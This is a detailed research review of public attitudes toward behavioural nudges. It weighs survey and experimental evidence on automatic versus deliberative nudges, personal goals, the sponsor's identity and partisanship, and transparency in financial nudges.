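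The strongest evidence that the preference depends on beliefs about effectiveness is that people switch when they learn, or are asked to assume, that the automatic nudge works better. People with a strict principle against bypassing deliberation wouldn't switch so easily. The preference also weakens when people evaluate each nudge separately, which counts against a strict principle too, because someone who objected strongly to automatic nudges should object to one even with no alternative to compare it to.

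But most people's principles aren't that strict. A person can value privacy and still accept a bag search at an airport because she thinks the extra safety is worth it. Similarly, someone can value deliberation and give some of it up for a large gain in pension saving. This would produce the switching Sunstein observed even if people weren't mistaken about what works. The perceived threat to autonomy, and the lower support for automatic nudges among people who want control, also suggest that agency matters to at least some people.

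A mistaken belief about effectiveness also can't easily explain why half of Americans opposed the organ donor default. They probably expected the default to work, by signing up people who had never decided to donate, and objected to that. A belief about which version works better could more plausibly decide people's preferences about hotel towels or cafeteria layouts, where less is at stake.

The evidence best fits a real but limited preference for deliberative nudges, which mistaken beliefs and side-by-side comparisons exaggerate. The strength of the preference probably also depends on what a person stands to lose by not paying attention. Researchers could measure it by telling people how many more savers or donors the automatic nudge would produce, and raising that number from zero until they switch to the automatic nudge.

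## Whether a nudge serves the person's own goals

Approval may also depend on what a nudge is for. Researchers often conclude that people approve of nudges that fit their own goals, but that conclusion can mean three different things.

Suppose a pub replaces its curved beer glasses with straight ones, which make it easier for customers to judge how much they have drunk. The new glasses may *benefit* a regular customer, because drinking less is good for his health. They may fit *most people's values*, if most people think drinking less is a good idea. And they may serve *a goal he holds*, if he has been trying to cut down. If he is happy with how much he drinks, the new glasses might still make him healthier, and most people might support them, but they wouldn't serve any goal of his.

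Thaler and Sunstein base their case for nudging on people's own goals, writing that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In a later comment, Sunstein argued that this standard covers many cases, because people often know what they want and many admit to self-control problems. He found it harder to apply when people's own judgement doesn't settle which nudge is best, and suggested then asking directly about people's welfare, or looking at what well-informed people pick when they choose actively. The economist Robert Sugden examined the claim that people want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles. He is more sceptical than Sunstein and thinks that self-control problems explain only a narrow range of cases.

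Surveys can help with this dispute, but they test different meanings of "fit". Hagman and colleagues compared nudges by who benefits. Reisch and Sunstein appealed to most people's interests or values without measuring those interests or values. Only a few studies asked respondents about their own goals.

### Benefits to oneself and to society

Hagman and colleagues (2015) asked 952 Swedish and American respondents to rate several nudges, including the climate fee on air fares, on how acceptable each was and how much it intruded on freedom of choice. The researchers classified each nudge as pro-self or pro-social. Jung and Mellers give quitting smoking and losing weight as examples of pro-self aims, and recycling and charitable giving as examples of pro-social ones.

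Sunstein summarises the results as showing that strong majorities in both countries supported a wide variety of the nudges. People accepted the pro-self nudges more often than the pro-social ones (p < 0.0001). A majority also found the nudges intrusive. Some respondents must therefore have accepted nudges that they thought intruded on their freedom, so they seem to think a good enough nudge can justify some intrusion. People with an individualistic worldview were less likely to accept the nudges, and people inclined to think analytically were less likely to find them intrusive.

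This comparison can't show that the beneficiary made the difference, because the pro-self and pro-social nudges also differed in other ways. For example, a charity default takes money from people who do nothing, while a nudge to lose weight usually doesn't. Hagman's doctoral thesis, *When are nudges acceptable?* (2018), reports a follow-up that varied the stated beneficiary instead. Describing nudges as good for society or for individuals made no difference to acceptance, though people still found the pro-social versions more intrusive.

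Laurens van Gestel and colleagues ran a similar test in *Who accepts nudges*, with 301 British adults. Participants imagined that their employer would make lunch orders vegetarian by default, use smaller plates in the cafeteria, or rearrange the buffet to put certain foods first. Half read that the aim was good health and half that it was sustainability. Overall acceptance didn't differ between the two groups. Smaller plates were the one clear exception, scoring 55 out of 100 when the employer wanted to reduce food waste and 46 when it wanted staff to eat less. This difference was in the opposite direction to Hagman's original result.

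The contrast in this experiment was weaker than the labels suggest. On a scale from 0 ("myself") to 100 ("society"), participants placed healthy eating at 16 but sustainable eating at only 48, so they thought a sustainable diet served both about equally. A nudge that helps only strangers might lose more support. But Jung and Mellers also found that support barely depended on whether a description stressed personal or social effects. Pro-social nudges probably get less support mainly because of what they ask people to give up.

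Linköping University, where Hagman wrote his thesis, advises that people are more likely to accept a nudge that benefits the individual than one that benefits society. This fairly describes the nudges he first tested, but officials shouldn't expect to make an unpopular pro-social nudge popular by describing it as good for the individual.

### Nudges to change the respondent's own behaviour

Most surveys cover policies that apply to everyone, so a respondent may approve of a nudge only because she hopes it will change other people. Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried to rule this out in *Better off, as judged by themselves* by asking 872 Americans and 843 Britons whether nudges to change their *own* behaviour were acceptable.

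Each participant read about five nudges that policymakers had used, one each for exercise, diet, smoking, alcohol and finance. The researchers randomly assigned people to read either "transparent" versions, whose workings are easy to identify, or "opaque" ones. For exercise, the transparent version was signs about the health benefits of stairs, and the opaque one was artwork in the stairwell. Participants then rated each nudge from 1 to 9 on how acceptable it was, how likely it was to change their behaviour for the better, and how much they wanted to change their behaviour through it.

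The table gives the average acceptability in each setting and how strongly it was correlated with the other two ratings.

| Setting | Average acceptability | Correlation with expected effect on oneself | Correlation with wanting to change this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 7.28 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Diet | 6.97 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Smoking | 6.55 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Smoking (smokers only) | – | 0.46 | 0.42 |
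| Alcohol | 6.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Finance | 4.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The transparent nudges averaged 6.96 and the opaque ones 5.86. The opaque nudges also scored above the midpoint of 5, except the one for finance. So people approve of nudges for themselves, not only for others. They also tended to find a nudge more acceptable when they wanted to use it to change their behaviour. Gold and colleagues conclude that, in a sense, people accept nudges because these will make them better off by their own standards.

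The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked whether people wanted to change through that method, not whether they had the goal. Someone who badly wants to drink less but thinks the shape of a glass is irrelevant would give a low rating, and so would someone who doesn't drink. The answers were also strongly correlated (0.62 to 0.85) with how much people expected the nudge to affect them, so participants may have treated the two questions as nearly the same.

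The smoking results are the most useful, because the researchers knew who smoked. Only about 14 percent of participants did, and it is hard to know what the non-smokers meant when they rated how much they wanted an anti-smoking nudge to change their behaviour. Among the 247 smokers, wanting the nudge to change their behaviour was more closely related to accepting it than in the whole sample. Smokers' acceptance had no clear relationship with how easily they could see how the nudge worked. They seem to have cared more about whether it would help them, although a sample of 247 could miss a weak relationship.

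Gold and colleagues also told all participants at the start that the methods were designed to help people make the best decision for their own health and wellbeing. This held the claimed benefit constant, so the study can't show how much approval depends on it. Participants who believed the statement may have rated the methods more favourably than they would rate a nudge they came across in a shop.

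Approval of financial nudges may depend on whether they fit most people's values. In a separate question, 63 percent of participants said that psychological methods should not be used for investment decisions, and 53 percent said the same about savings. Gold and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone can agree that very sugary food is unhealthy, but the best investment depends on how much risk a person wants to take. A label that marks risky investments in red could steer some people away from investments that suit them. The need for fit would also explain why Americans like automatic pension enrolment, since most people need retirement savings even if they disagree about how to invest them.

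But the study had only one pair of finance nudges, and the opaque one was unusually demanding. A bank would decide how to invest a customer's money unless she filled in paperwork to opt out, which barely fits the definition of a nudge as something easy to avoid. People may also have suspected the bank of investing for its own profit.

### Wanting the goal and struggling with it

Van Gestel and colleagues separated the goal from the nudge by asking about people's motivation before describing any nudges. They measured both *autonomous motivation*, which means having one's own reasons, such as wanting to take responsibility for one's health, and *controlled motivation*, such as feeling pressure from others. They also measured several aspects of people's ability to self-regulate, including self-control and how difficult they found it to eat a healthy or sustainable diet.

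There are two plausible guesses about who would welcome a nudge. It could be people who want to eat better, or people who find it hard. The table shows how many points higher acceptance was, on a scale from 0 to 100, for someone one standard deviation higher in motivation or difficulty but equal on the other measures. (These figures are converted from the published coefficients.)

| Nudge | Average acceptance | More autonomous motivation | More difficulty |
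|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian lunch by default | 43 | +10 | −1 (not significant) |
| Smaller plates | 50 | +7 | +2 (not significant) |
| Healthier or more sustainable food first | 71 | +13 | +2 (not significant) |

Autonomous motivation predicted acceptance of all three nudges. Difficulty didn't predict acceptance of any of them, and neither did controlled motivation, which includes feeling pressure from others. The study is fairly small, but the estimates for difficulty are precise enough to make an increase in acceptance of more than about 6 points unlikely for any nudge.

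The other measures of ability gave inconsistent results. People with more self-control were keener on smaller plates, but people more confident that they could eat well were less keen on them. With five measures of ability and three nudges, the researchers had fifteen chances to find a relationship. They found three, and these don't form a pattern.

All the measures together explained between 7 and 22 percent of the differences in acceptance, so most of the disagreement came from something else. The type of nudge mattered more than a moderate difference in motivation. Rearranging the buffet scored 28 points higher than the vegetarian default, even though both had the same broad aim. Participants also rated the rearrangement as more in line with their own goal (56 against 41). Some may want to eat better without giving up meat, but others may have said a measure fitted their goal because they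 liked it. The motivation scores are better evidence because people gave them before reading about the nudges.

These results don't quite test Thaler and Sunstein's idea. The person they have in mind wants to eat better but keeps failing. That excludes people who eat well without effort and people who eat badly but don't mind. The published analysis estimates the effects of motivation and difficulty separately, so it can't show whether people with both are especially keen on nudges. The closest evidence is from Felsen and colleagues, whose respondents liked the programmes more if they said they could use help.

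In *Paternalistic interventions* (2025), Bartling and Srinivasan report an experiment with real payments on a large sample of Americans. Some were "Choosers", who picked between two bonuses, and others were "Choice Architects", who could intervene in the choice. Choosers who saw themselves as more error-prone wanted more intervention. Demand was also higher for information than for restrictions on choice, and it rose when Choosers could withhold consent.

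This result is compatible with the finding that difficulty doesn't matter, because the two studies concern different kinds of problem. Someone who picks the wrong bonus has misjudged which option is better, and information can correct that without conflicting with what she wants. But people who find healthy eating difficult often know which lunch is healthier, and they may also enjoy the less healthy one. The same person could therefore easily want advice about the bonus and resent being given a smaller plate.

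People who share a nudge's goal don't always approve of the nudge. *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports online experiments in three countries. Most participants accepted soft government interventions, but a substantial proportion opposed them and preferred the government just to provide information. Some refused to make the choice the government was promoting, although they would have made it without the nudge. According to Gold and colleagues, the opponents worried about manipulation and about a slippery slope towards interventions without consent.

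### Approval of nudges for other people

Gold and colleagues had good reason to ask about people's own behaviour, because several earlier findings suggest that people prefer nudges aimed at others. In a 2013 review of attitudes to government measures for changing health-related behaviour, Stephanie Diepeveen and colleagues found that support was highest among people who didn't engage in the targeted behaviour. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser later found that smokers approved of some nudges less than non-smokers did, which fits this pattern.

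The simplest explanation is that a measure against smoking doesn't burden non-smokers. Gold and colleagues add two others. Non-smokers may want to avoid paying for other people's ill health through taxes or insurance premiums, or they may have what economists call "meddlesome preferences" about how others should behave in matters that are none of their business. Approval ratings don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for policy because a cost to taxpayers is a legitimate reason to care about someone's smoking, while mere disapproval may not be.

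In Cornwell and Krantz's 2014 experiment, support was lower when the justification was about "you" instead of people in general. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between smokers and non-smokers, because the researchers varied the wording themselves. But it doesn't prove that respondents only wanted to change others. A policy to help "you" eat less also implies that the reader eats too much, and some respondents may have objected to that.

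People also tend to think that nudges work better on others than on themselves. Bang, Shu and Weber reported this in 2018, and found that people's acceptance of a nudge depended on how well they expected it to work on others. Their two studies differed on whether acceptance also depended on the effect people expected on themselves. Gold and colleagues found a similar but small gap. On their nine-point scale, participants expected nudges to be more effective for the population than for themselves by 0.17 points for diet, 0.26 for alcohol and 0.45 for smoking. The smoking gap is the least surprising, since most participants did not smoke. For exercise, participants expected nudges to be 0.24 points more effective for themselves than for the population.

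The preference for nudging others could also partly explain the motivation results. In the study by van Gestel and colleagues, people with more autonomous motivation were more confident that they could eat well (a correlation of 0.50) and found it less difficult (−0.31). Many of the most motivated were probably eating fairly well already. They may have approved of the buffet nudge because it served their own goal, or because it would improve their colleagues' lunches without requiring any change from them. The regressions adjusted for confidence and difficulty, but the researchers did not measure what participants ate.

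People's behavior when they can control someone else's choices is better evidence of their motives. In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) let participants decide which combinations of earlier and later payments another person could choose from. When the available options included one paying nothing sooner and 15 later, 15 percent of participants withheld the option paying 2 sooner and 9 later, and 31 percent withheld the option paying 4 sooner and 2 later. Participants often removed impatient options even though they could have given advice, and they believed that removing these options helped the other person.

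Ambuehl and colleagues compared several explanations. People might act on accurate beliefs about what others want. They might remove options they wish they could resist, assuming that others share their weakness. Or they might try to align other people's choices with their own aspirations. The researchers found that the last explanation fit best and could also explain support for real paternalistic policies.

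If that is right, the claim that a nudge fits most people's values is an unreliable reason to think it serves the people it affects. A respondent who approves of smaller portions may sincerely believe that others want to eat less, when she is thinking of how she would like to live. The experiment was about removing options, which nudges don't do, so it is better evidence of how people think about others' interests than of how they judge nudges.

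Most people choose to inform others rather than control them when they can do either. Bartling and Srinivasan found that the Choice Architects, like the Choosers, preferred information to restrictions. *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment with 14,000 Americans that found strong support for giving people information and significant resistance to taking away their freedom of choice. *Paternalism Across the World*, by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, found the same preference for softer measures among about 60,000 people in 58 countries, with wide variation between and within countries.

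### Whether a nudge can override a person's goals

People's goals would matter less for policy if nudges couldn't make them act against those goals. In *Nudgeability*, De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) reviewed studies of when nudges change behaviour and concluded that "people cannot be nudged into something they do not want".

One proposal is that nudges most affect people who are undecided, torn or indifferent. On this account, people who firmly want something else ignore the nudge, and people who already favor the promoted choice would make it anyway, so the effect follows an inverted U. In one study, a default that put part of people's tax refunds into savings had no effect on people who already had plans for the money. In another, a default encouraging hotel guests to reuse towels had much less effect on guests who were already very environmentally conscious. Nudges that showed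 what other people do had more influence on people who felt ambivalent or didn't care much about the choice.

This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. In some of the studies, researchers attributed a nudge's failure to people's preferences only after it had failed, and a nudge can fail for many reasons. De Ridder and colleagues also point out that few people undo a default when later given the chance. They take this as indirect evidence that the default hadn't overruled anyone's preferences, but the same inertia that makes people accept a default could stop them from undoing it.

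One field study in the review doesn't fit, because it found that default electricity contracts led poorer households to pay more than they would have wanted to. De Ridder and colleagues also say that the evidence is too thin for strong conclusions about the inverted U, and that most of it concerns uncontroversial behaviour such as healthy eating and reducing plastic waste. A safer conclusion is that clear preferences usually weaken a nudge, as long as people notice the choice and find it easy to act on.

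This evidence affects how we should interpret approval figures, although it doesn't measure approval itself. People who hold a goal most firmly are likely to approve of a nudge towards it, but if the inverted U is right, the nudge often doesn't affect them. Those it affects most have no settled view, so it is unclear what "as judged by themselves" would mean for them. A large majority could therefore approve of a nudge without much support from the people whose behaviour it changes.

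People who firmly oppose the goal may also object to a nudge that wouldn't work on them, perhaps because they resent having to opt out or worry about others who won't notice it. Most Europeans rejected the default donation to the Red Cross even though anyone could decline it.

The most direct evidence would be the opinions of people whose choices a nudge had changed. Gold and colleagues cite a field experiment in which conference organisers made the vegetarian meal the default. The share choosing it rose from 13 to 89 percent, and 90 percent of the people exposed to the default approved of it. The default therefore changed the meal of 76 in every 100 people. If everyone answered, at least 66 of those 76 approved, even if the group included all 10 people in every 100 who did not. Most of the 76 had no strong objection to a vegetarian lunch, though some may have accepted it only after eating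 it.

This approval is much higher than the average of 43 out of 100 for the vegetarian default that van Gestel and colleagues described to their participants. The settings differ, since one conference meal is a smaller imposition than every lunch at work. But people may also judge nudges more harshly when they only imagine them. De Ridder and colleagues report that people who read about a hypothetical nudge expected it to harm their autonomy, while a separate group who encountered the same nudge didn't report feeling less autonomous.

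Approval after a real nudge is sometimes less informative. In another workplace experiment that Gold and colleagues cite, setting adjustable desks to the standing position by default raised the rate of standing from 1.8 to 13.1 percent. Afterwards, 56.5 percent of employees said it was acceptable to influence them unconsciously in this way. Because the default changed behavior so little, nearly all of that approval could have come from employees who kept sitting.

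## How the sponsor and purpose of a nudge affect approval

In a 2019 book, Sunstein and Reisch concluded from their surveys that most citizens of most nations "have no views, either positive or negative, about nudging in general", and that they judge a particular nudge by whether they approve of its purposes and effects (quoted in Rafaï, Ribaillier and Jullien, 2022, *The impact on nudge acceptability judgements of framing and consultation*). On this account, people have no general opinion of defaults, but they like automatic pension saving and dislike an automatic carbon charge.

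If that is right, changing the purpose of a nudge should change approval even when the method stays the same. Changing the sponsor might also change approval, because people often guess a nudge's purpose from who is behind it. The large surveys couldn't test the sponsor's effect because they named no party or leader.

### The same nudge under Bush and Obama

When David Cameron's government began nudging in Britain, most of the complaints about coercion came from the left. Most of the scepticism about a similar team set up by the Obama administration came from the right, and one commentator on Fox News called the effort "propaganda and mind control". Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) ran four experiments, reported in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, to test whether people were judging the method or the politics.

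In the first, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as automatic enrolment and telling people how others behave. The researchers randomly paired each nudge with an example of its use. Two examples had left-leaning aims (getting poor people to claim food stamps and pupils to take safe-sex classes), and two had right-leaning aims (getting high earners to claim a tax break on capital gains and pupils to take classes on intelligent design). A fifth version had no political example. The researchers told people to set the example aside and judge the nudge "as a general approach to public policy". People rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The researchers then averaged these ratings.

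In the second experiment, 355 people read about automatic enrolment in pensions, which a 2006 law encouraged. The Bush and Obama administrations had both enforced the law. One group read that the Bush administration had enforced it, another that the Obama administration had, and a third that "lawmakers" had.

The last two experiments tested policymakers. The researchers recruited 107 senior state and local officials from a Harvard course and 48 city mayors at a conference, and described automatic enrolment to them using either a left-leaning or a right-leaning example.

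The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more people at each end of the political scale liked the nudge when it was paired with their own side's aim or president.

| Respondents | What differed | Very liberal | Very conservative | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Left- or right-leaning example | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| Adults | Obama or Bush administration | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
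| Senior officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| Mayors | Safe-sex or intelligent-design classes | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

A shift of half a standard deviation would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 69th percentile. The researchers read these estimates for the two extremes off a fitted line. People nearer the centre shifted less, and moderates hardly at all.

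The first experiment is the most convincing. The reversal appeared for all five nudges, and also when the researchers compared each person's ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning examples. The Bush and Obama result is weaker. The researchers left out 73 people who had heard of the law, and including them raises the p-value from 0.05 to 0.12. Leaving them out is defensible, because someone who knows the law may already have a view of it, but the result then applies only to people who hadn't heard of the law.

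The reversal looks larger among policymakers than among the public, but the samples are too small to show that it is. The p-values for officials and mayors are also one-tailed, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double them, to about 0.03 and 0.16. There is therefore reasonable evidence that senior officials react this way, but only weak evidence that mayors do. At the least, experience in government doesn't seem to prevent the reversal.

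When the nudges were presented without a political example or sponsor, liberals and conservatives rated them about equally. The correlation between politics and approval was 0.00 in the first experiment and −0.06 in the second. This suggests nudging itself doesn't divide Americans by party. Sunstein found the same when he asked people to choose between automatic and deliberative nudges.

Tannenbaum and colleagues call the reversal a bias. They suggest that people replace a hard question (is this method acceptable?) with an easier one (do I like this aim, or this president?). Some of the shift could be reasonable, though. A liberal who reads that officials could use defaults to put pupils into classes on intelligent design learns how governments might use defaults, and may trust the tool less. This argument is weaker for the Bush and Obama experiment, because the law and its aim were the same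 in both versions and any later administration could use the tool.

The researchers advise policymakers to leave out partisan information where they can, or to give examples from both sides. They admit that a government usually can't hide who sponsored a bill.

### Friends, companies and governments

People infer a sponsor's motive as well as its party. Bang, Shu and Weber (2018), in *The role of perceived effectiveness on the acceptability of choice architecture*, varied whether a friend, a company or a government made a change, and asked people what they thought the motive was. They measured acceptability by how far people agreed, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I am glad that [source] made this change". The table gives results from their second study, which had 226 American participants.

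| Change | Sponsor | Motives people inferred | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller plates | Close friend | Healthier eating 48% | 4.78 |
| Smaller plates | Buffet restaurant | Money 77% | 4.24 |
| Smaller plates | Government cafeteria | Healthier eating 47% | 4.25 |
| Describing beef as lean or by its fat | Grocery store | Money 80% | 4.09 |
| Describing beef as lean or by its fat | Government | Money 23% | 3.50 |
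| Calling an air-fare surcharge a carbon offset | Airline | Money 51%, sustainability 36% | 4.42 |
| Calling an air-fare surcharge a carbon offset | Government | Money 41%, sustainability 47% | 4.30 |
| Organ donation by default | Insurance company | Health 50% | 3.80 |
| Organ donation by default | Government | Health 74% | 4.18 |

Approval clearly varied with the motive people attributed to a change. It averaged 5.09 when they attributed the change to concern for the environment, 4.66 for health, and 3.72 for money.

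Bang and colleagues then estimated that a change was 0.49 points less acceptable when it came from a company instead of a friend, and 0.57 points less acceptable when it came from a government. After they accounted for the sponsor's perceived motives, the difference for companies fell to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the sponsor's perceived motives, rather than its identity, make a change less acceptable.

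That holds for companies but not for governments. The government penalty fell only to 0.38, so about two-thirds remained. This is still two and a half times its standard error, which would normally count as statistically significant. Something other than the motives on the researchers' list made people less happy with a change when the government made it. It may have been distrust, which was also associated with lower approval in the five-country survey, or a feeling that the government had no business getting involved.

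The individual scenarios support this reading. Four-fifths of participants thought the grocery store wanted to make money from its beef labels, and fewer than a quarter thought the government did, yet they preferred the store's version by 0.59 points. People expect a shop to present its own products favourably, and may wonder why the government would get involved. The buffet restaurant and the government cafeteria scored almost the same for smaller plates, although participants mostly attributed greed to the restaurant and concern for health to the cafeteria. Only the organ donation scenario fits the conclusion.

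Another limit is that the friend appeared only in the scenario about plates, so the comparison with friends depends on one small domestic change. The study also didn't randomly assign motives, so people may credit the restaurant with good intentions because they like the smaller plates. To find out whether motives change approval, researchers would have to tell some people that the restaurant wanted to cut costs and others that it wanted to improve its customers' health.

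Other evidence on sponsors is mixed. A literature review in *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* names the sponsor and perceived effectiveness as two important factors associated with acceptability. But TherapyToronto, summarising what appears to be the study by Gold and colleagues, reports that more than 1,700 people in the United States and the United Kingdom cared much less about which expert had proposed a nudge than about how it worked and how effective it was. These results are compatible if people care who the sponsor is mainly because it helps them judge the motive. Gold and colleagues told all participants at the start that the methods were meant to benefit the people nudged, so changing the expert would have given participants little new information about motive.

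A sponsor might also win approval by consulting the people affected, as Sunstein and Reisch suggested. Rafaï and colleagues tested this by asking 171 people to judge four nudges: less sugar by default in a university's coffee machines, a message to hotel guests about reusing towels, a text message encouraging people to vote, and software that tracks employees' working hours. Half the participants read that the sponsor had consulted representatives of the people affected. The results were mixed, and mentioning the consultation sometimes lowered approval. With so few participants, recruited through social media, the experiment can't show that consultation lowers approval in general, but it gives officials little reason to expect that announcing a consultation will raise it.

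### Support for nudges and for nudging

Tannenbaum and colleagues asked about one method at a time, whereas Hopkins and Lawlor's *Behavioural insights policies in Canada* (2025) asked about the whole practice in two surveys of about 2,000 Canadians each.

The first survey, in August 2023, covered thirty nudges, and each person approved or disapproved of a random fifteen. Half were the hypothetical policies from Reisch and Sunstein's survey. The others were nudges that the Canadian government's behavioural unit had used, such as tax reminders and stickers that help people sort their rubbish. Average approval was 71 percent for the real nudges and 60 percent for the hypothetical ones. All but four won majority approval. The default donation to the Red Cross had the lowest approval, at 22 percent, and promoting online renewal of driving licences had the highest, at 89 percent.

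The hypothetical nudges include subliminal advertising and defaults that take money, while many of the real ones are reminders or conveniences that hardly anyone would object to. The 11-point gap therefore doesn't show that people approve of a nudge more once a government has adopted it.

In the second survey, in June 2024, respondents read a short description of "behavioural insights", the name many governments use for this kind of work. They read that governments use ideas from psychology to improve their policies, and that some people have concerns about ethics and effectiveness. They wrote down what came to mind, then rated their support on a six-point scale. About 50 percent supported the practice, 30 percent opposed it and 20 percent said they didn't know. The written answers were less favourable, with 20 percent positive, 38 percent negative and 30 percent uncertain.

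Hopkins and Lawlor conclude that Canadians like specific nudges more than the general practice of nudging. They suggest that a policy against distracted driving makes people think of lives saved, while a question about nudging in general also makes them think of manipulation and invasions of privacy.

The ratings support this conclusion less than they seem to. The first survey made people choose between approving and disapproving, but the second let them say they didn't know. Among those who gave an opinion in the second survey, 62 percent supported the practice, slightly above average approval of the hypothetical nudges and only 3 or 4 points below the average for all thirty. Making the others choose could have moved that figure either way, but the gap between 71 and 50 percent is mostly due to the "don't know" option and the choice of nudges.

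The written answers are better evidence of unease because respondents weren't choosing from a list. They may still exaggerate it, since people find it easier to write a complaint than to explain why they have none. The description had also just mentioned ethical concerns, while none of the thirty nudges in the first survey included a similar warning.

Conservatives were more negative than liberals about the general practice, by 0.52 points on the six-point scale, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. In the American research, the political gap disappeared when nobody named a party. The Canadian question didn't name one either, but it asked about "governments in Canada" when the Liberal Party was in power, and many Canadians apparently took the word "government" as a political cue. Conservatives who disliked the practice often brought up Prime Minister Justin Trudeau or his party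 unprompted, while liberals almost never mentioned a politician.

### Whether people have a view of nudging

Sunstein and Reisch's claim that most people have no view, taken literally, doesn't fit the Canadian results. Only 20 percent chose "don't know", and only 13 percent both chose it and wrote an uncertain answer. These results come from one country, where governments have used nudges for about a decade, though few Canadians are likely to have noticed.

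However, people can answer a survey question without having held an opinion beforehand. Hopkins and Lawlor found that many people qualified their answers by saying they knew little about the subject, and that both liberals and conservatives seemed to be answering a question about the government rather than about nudges. In the American experiments, a single example shifted people's ratings of a general method, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the example. People with settled opinions about defaults wouldn't have changed their ratings so easily.

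A minority do seem to have a general view of nudges. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured libertarianism with questions such as whether it is the government's business to protect people from themselves. When the nudges came without a political example, more libertarian people rated them lower (a correlation of −0.22). With an example, that correlation shrank to −0.10, and ratings were more strongly correlated with people's opinion of the example's aim (0.30). Like the individualists in Jung and Mellers's survey, these more libertarian people probably object to government involvement in general.

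The claim that people judge a nudge by its purpose and effects leaves out the method. *An experimental investigation into whether choice architecture interventions are considered ethical* (Turetski, Rondina and colleagues, 2023) tested method and purpose together. The study combined five aims (organ donation, retirement saving, flu vaccination, flood insurance and electric cars) with five methods (defaults, incentives, reminders, making information more noticeable, and telling people what others do). It also varied the reason given for each intervention, such as its effectiveness or how easily people could resist it. Each of the 483 participants judged five of the resulting 125 scenarios, plus an extreme one to check that they were paying attention.

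The method affected acceptability far more than the aim did. Both effects were statistically significant, with test scores of 283 for method and 26 for aim. The reason given had no clear effect overall. Defaults were less acceptable on average than every other method, and people saw them as a greater threat to their autonomy. The gaps between methods varied with the aim, but defaults were among the least acceptable options for nearly every aim, so this variation doesn't show that people are neutral about defaults until they learn what one is for.

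The experiment answers a narrow question well. The researchers published their plan in advance and tested every combination of method and aim, so the aims can't explain why defaults did badly. But about 60 percent of recruits failed the attention checks or dropped out for other reasons, and the researchers forgot to ask about age and sex, so nobody knows whom the sample represents. Only about nineteen people judged each scenario, too few to show which method suits which aim.

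The comparison between 283 and 26 also understates the importance of purpose, because all five aims were respectable and participants read at the start that nudges encourage people to act in their own best interests or for the general welfare. None of the defaults favoured a religion or a political party. Sunstein's American survey did include such defaults, and approval differed more between its most and least popular defaults than between the information and default versions of any policy that Jung and Mellers tested. So the purpose can change approval more than the method does, but the method makes a substantial difference even when people accept the purpose.

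Sunstein and Reisch could reply that a default, unlike a reminder, changes what happens to people who do nothing, so anyone who objects to this is objecting to an effect. Many people probably do think this way. But if "effects" include everything that happens to a person who does nothing, the claim covers most objections to defaults and no longer implies that the method is unimportant. It would still be hard to reconcile with the European survey, where the hidden cinema message was less popular than the open one, although both only tried to persuade people of the same thing.

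## Financial nudges in Australia and the effect of explaining a nudge

A bank or government that worries about hidden influence can tell people how a nudge works. In earlier surveys, people found open nudges more acceptable than hidden ones, which seemed to show that they would approve of such explanations. But Michaelsen (2024) points out in *Transparency and nudging* that those surveys usually compared different nudges, so people may have preferred the open ones for other reasons. A better test is to show people the same nudge with and without an explanation.

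Van den Akker and Sunstein (2025) ran this test in Australia in *Do people like financial nudges*. They wrote eighteen interventions, based on ones that a large financial institution had tried or was considering. Each intervention paired one of nine methods with one of two aims, spending less or saving more. Six of the methods were automatic and three were deliberative, giving twelve automatic interventions and six deliberative ones.

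Each intervention had an "opaque" version, which only described it, and a "transparent" version, which added an explanation of how it changes behaviour. For example, under one default, banks give every new customer a savings account unless the customer opts out. The transparent version added that more people end up with savings accounts this way than if they had to ask for one.

The analysis covers 1,891 people from a sample designed to represent the Australian population. Each person read eight scenarios, two from each combination of version and aim, and rated six statements about each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The table shows the average ratings and the estimated effect of each feature, in points.

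| Statement | Average | Explained compared with unexplained | Deliberative compared with automatic | Spending compared with saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I approve of it | 3.50 | −0.005 | +0.153 | −0.175 |
| It has clear benefits | 3.54 | +0.022 | +0.117 | −0.164 |
| It is ethical | 3.51 | +0.007 | +0.162 | −0.153 |
| It is manipulative | 2.99 | +0.034 | −0.134 | +0.124 |
| I would use it | 3.26 | −0.015 | +0.124 | −0.155 |
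| I would use it if my bank applied it | 3.20 | −0.015 | +0.115 | −0.174 |

Explaining an intervention had no statistically significant effect on any of the six ratings. All the differences in the last two columns were significant. The 95 percent margin of error for approval is about 0.11 points either way, so an explanation is unlikely to change average approval by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

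Van den Akker and Sunstein call people "highly supportive" of the interventions, which is too strong for an average rating halfway between neutral and "agree". They also conclude from the neutral average for manipulation that people didn't, on average, find the interventions manipulative. But the answers varied widely. Given an average of 2.99 and a standard deviation of 1.2, people must have agreed that the intervention was manipulative in at least 18 percent of the ratings, and probably in many more.

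### Why the explanations made so little difference

The opaque versions already explained a lot. The credit card version said that customers are more likely to choose a repayment option if the provider has pre-selected it, which is how the nudge works. The automatic bill payment version said that the money leaves the account without the customer having to consciously accept the bill. Van den Akker and Sunstein acknowledge that the interventions may have been too clear for further explanation to matter.

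Michaelsen's criteria make this problem look worse. He suggests that if transparency is meant to prevent manipulation, people need to know at least that a nudge is present and what behaviour it is designed to encourage. Both Australian versions included this information. The study therefore tests whether people care about also being told how the nudge works, and can't show how they would react to discovering an undisclosed nudge.

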